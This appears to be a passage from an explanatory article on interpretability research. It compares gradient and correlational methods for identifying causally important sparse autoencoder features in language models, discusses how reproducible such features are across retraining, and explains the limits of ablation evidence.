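Guo and colleagues tested four language models on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language and doing simple arithmetic. They selected features with 7,063 prompts and measured effects with another 1,755. The outcome was the log-probability of the answer. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. The table gives the median size of the first-order effect relative to the probe's coefficient, and how often each method predicted the direction of an ablation's effect.

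| Model | First-order effect as a share of probe coefficient | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than a coin flip partly because it read only the last position in the prompt. It therefore predicted no effect for a feature that was active only earlier, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. This affected about a third of the selected features in the first three models, so the low percentages don't mean that correlations usually point in the wrong direction.

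The gradient matched the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, as expected from calculus, so larger steps are a better test. When the researchers steered by each feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the measured effect differed from the gradient's first-order estimate by more than half for most features.

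Gradients also helped to choose features. At the highest observed activation, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, a statistical importance score called FDFI did so in 3, and the probe coefficient in 1. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", chosen as an illustration, removing the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

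Correlational scores were still useful. Ablating sets of up to ten features chosen by FDFI had larger average effects on Gemma 2 2B than ablating sets chosen by gradient. Tiwari and colleagues found something similar with their truth probe. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6% of answers. A selection that also took account of how active each feature was flipped 18%, without using any gradients of the model's answer. Ablating the 16 features that ranked highly by both alignment and gradient flipped 13%.

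Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, examined a different correlational measure: the overlap between the SAE features active when a model answers a question directly and those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning. A large overlap might suggest that the written explanation reflects what produces the direct answer. To test this, they ablated the shared features during the direct answer and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

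The amount of overlap barely predicted how much ablating the shared features lowered the answer's probability. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median causal effect, compared with 50% overall (a lift of 1.08). Ablating the shared features did lower the probability substantially, while ablating the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the two edits were equally large. Overlap can thus identify a set of features worth testing without indicating how much the answer depends on them.

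### Whether retraining finds the same features

SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

Causal estimates can depend on which SAE a researcher uses. Suppose a prediction rises by 0.10 per unit along one direction and doesn't depend on a second, perpendicular direction. One SAE might learn a feature along each, with effects of 0.10 and 0 per unit. Another might learn two features at 45 degrees to the first direction, one on either side, each with an effect of about 0.07 per unit. All four numbers are correct, and removing both features has the same total effect in either SAE. But a researcher with only the second SAE would report two moderately important features instead of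 one important feature and one irrelevant one.

This seems to happen in real models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but as a group they covered much the same directions in every run. Removing such a group may therefore have a more reproducible effect than removing one member.

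Evidence from October 2026 suggests that larger SAEs reproduce a smaller share of their features when retrained from different starting weights. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), retrained SAEs matched on 91.8% of features when they had 512 features, but on 54.5% when they had 32,768. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. For one type of SAE, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of the features learned from 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features.

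Whether the most important features are also the stable ones is less clear. Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than masking four times as many unstable ones. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in five models, including GPT-2, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features recurred, compared with 47% to 63% of all features. These results may be compatible, because the masking experiment sampled features at random and would rarely have included the top 50. Recurrence was low among the top 50 because different SAEs divided up a single dominant direction in the activations differently. Removing that direction before training raised their recurrence to at least 73%.

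A sensible precaution is to train several SAEs and check that the feature and its effect both reappear. If that takes too much compute, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) shows that statistics from a single run can predict which features are stable. A convincing description of the feature is not enough, because Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly.

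### From the model to the world

If removing a reproducible feature lowers the classifier's prediction, and the edited state is realistic, then the prediction depends on that feature for those inputs. Guo and colleagues note that the feature need not be the only mechanism, or a necessary one. Finding no effect is also hard to interpret. Suppose the prediction were $0.32+0.46\max(x_1,x_2)$, so that either the invoice number or the billing feature could raise it alone. Removing just one of them from a billing email would change nothing, while removing both would lower the prediction by 0.46.

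Even a perfect edit cannot show whether the feature matters outside the model. In the priority contracts example, politeness had no effect on the support agents, but the reply rate for polite emails was ten percentage points higher on each topic because of who sent them. A classifier trained on those records could learn this pattern exactly. Ablating its politeness feature would then lower its prediction for a polite billing email from 0.80 to 0.70. That drop is the correct causal effect on the classifier, but it reflects confounding in the training records, which editing activations cannot remove.
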